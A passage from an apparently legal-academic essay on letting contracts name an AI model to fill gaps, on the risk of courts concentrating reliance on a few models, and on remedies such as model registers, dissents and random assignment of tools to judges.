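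### Choosing a model by contract

Arbel and Hoffman also propose that the parties to a contract choose a model themselves, by agreeing to a choice-of-model clause under which a named model gives the first answer in a dispute over a missing or ambiguous term. The sample wording refers to "Model X, version Y or any successor" and an agreed procedure for prompting it. Contracts already do something similar when they name a dictionary or adopt an industry's standard definitions.

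Such a clause could protect unusual bargains, such as the licence that let its holder pass on the rights without the owner's consent. All six models misread that licence when the term allowing this was hidden. If the parties ran their draft through the chosen model before signing, they would see that it defaulted to the usual rule and could make sure the text stated the unusual one.

But a party that dislikes the model's prediction may keep quiet, because raising the point could endanger the deal. A gap in the final contract might then mean either that both sides accepted the prediction or that one of them hoped the problem would never arise. Arbel and Hoffman think courts would have to find out which by looking at how the parties negotiated and the answers they got from the model.

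These clauses seem more likely to concentrate reliance on a few models than to spread it, although a shipping contract might name one company's model and a software licence another's. Lawyers often draft from old templates, and standard forms dominate fields such as derivatives and construction. If a leading form named one model, thousands of contracts would name it too, without anyone making a fresh choice. Arbel and Hoffman leave open which companies would dominate and who could afford access.

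Their rule for updates could worsen this concentration. They argue that a clause naming a model without a version should cover later versions, as references to technical standards usually do. One company's update could then change how courts fill gaps in all those contracts at once. Parties can specify a version, but the company may withdraw it before a dispute arises.

A clause can also name several models. Arbel and Hoffman tried this with their six models, and a strict majority rule produced no answer for eight of the 119 contracts. They think a panel is useful for repeating and contesting a prediction but not for verifying it independently, because the models' errors are strongly correlated. They recommend that the question go back to ordinary argument in court when the models disagree.

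### Dissents, rivals and random assignment

Courts can also keep a common answer from becoming entrenched after many judges have seen it. A signed dissent preserves the losing reading and its reasons, so a later court can adopt it without starting again, although most trial judges sit alone and have no colleague to dissent. Newsom's separate opinions helped in a related way because they included his exact questions. This let Nielsen and colleagues repeat the one about the trampoline, and less than a year after the decision they found that the replacement for one of his two models leaned toward the opposite answer.

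Opposing lawyers do similar work at trial, unless one side has no lawyer or the claim is too small to justify paying for research. If a legal question keeps coming up in small claims, a court could choose one case and appoint a lawyer to argue the neglected side. That would cost far more than the claim is worth, but the result could guide hundreds of other cases.

Rival treatises can also help preserve disagreement if research tools keep them separate. A court service could buy two tools that draw on different treatises and make sure judges use both. Otherwise one treatise may end up with nearly all the readers, as Nimmer did in copyright.

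To monitor concentration, a court service needs to know which model each product uses. If judges divide equally among four products, two judges picked at random will use the same product 25 per cent of the time. If three of the four products run on the same model, the two judges will rely on the same model 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Suppliers could report each product's model and version, including every change, at little cost. An appeal court that found a shared misreading could use a register of these reports to identify which other decisions to check, though the register wouldn't correct the misreading itself.

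A court service could also assign AI tools to judges at random. If judges with one tool ruled for buyers far more often than judges with another, the tools would be the likely cause. Judges who wrote down their own readings before seeing any AI answer would provide an independent comparison. The JudgeGPT experiment randomly assigned access to an AI tool among more than 1,500 judges, so random assignment is feasible on a large scale. The objection is that the outcome of a farmer's case might depend on which tool the judge received, though outcomes already depend on which judge hears the case.

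Randomising the order in which a tool lists the readings avoids most of that unfairness, because every judge sees the same information. If ten judges in a hundred adopt whichever of two readings comes first, all ten will adopt the same one under a fixed order, but about five will adopt each under a random order.
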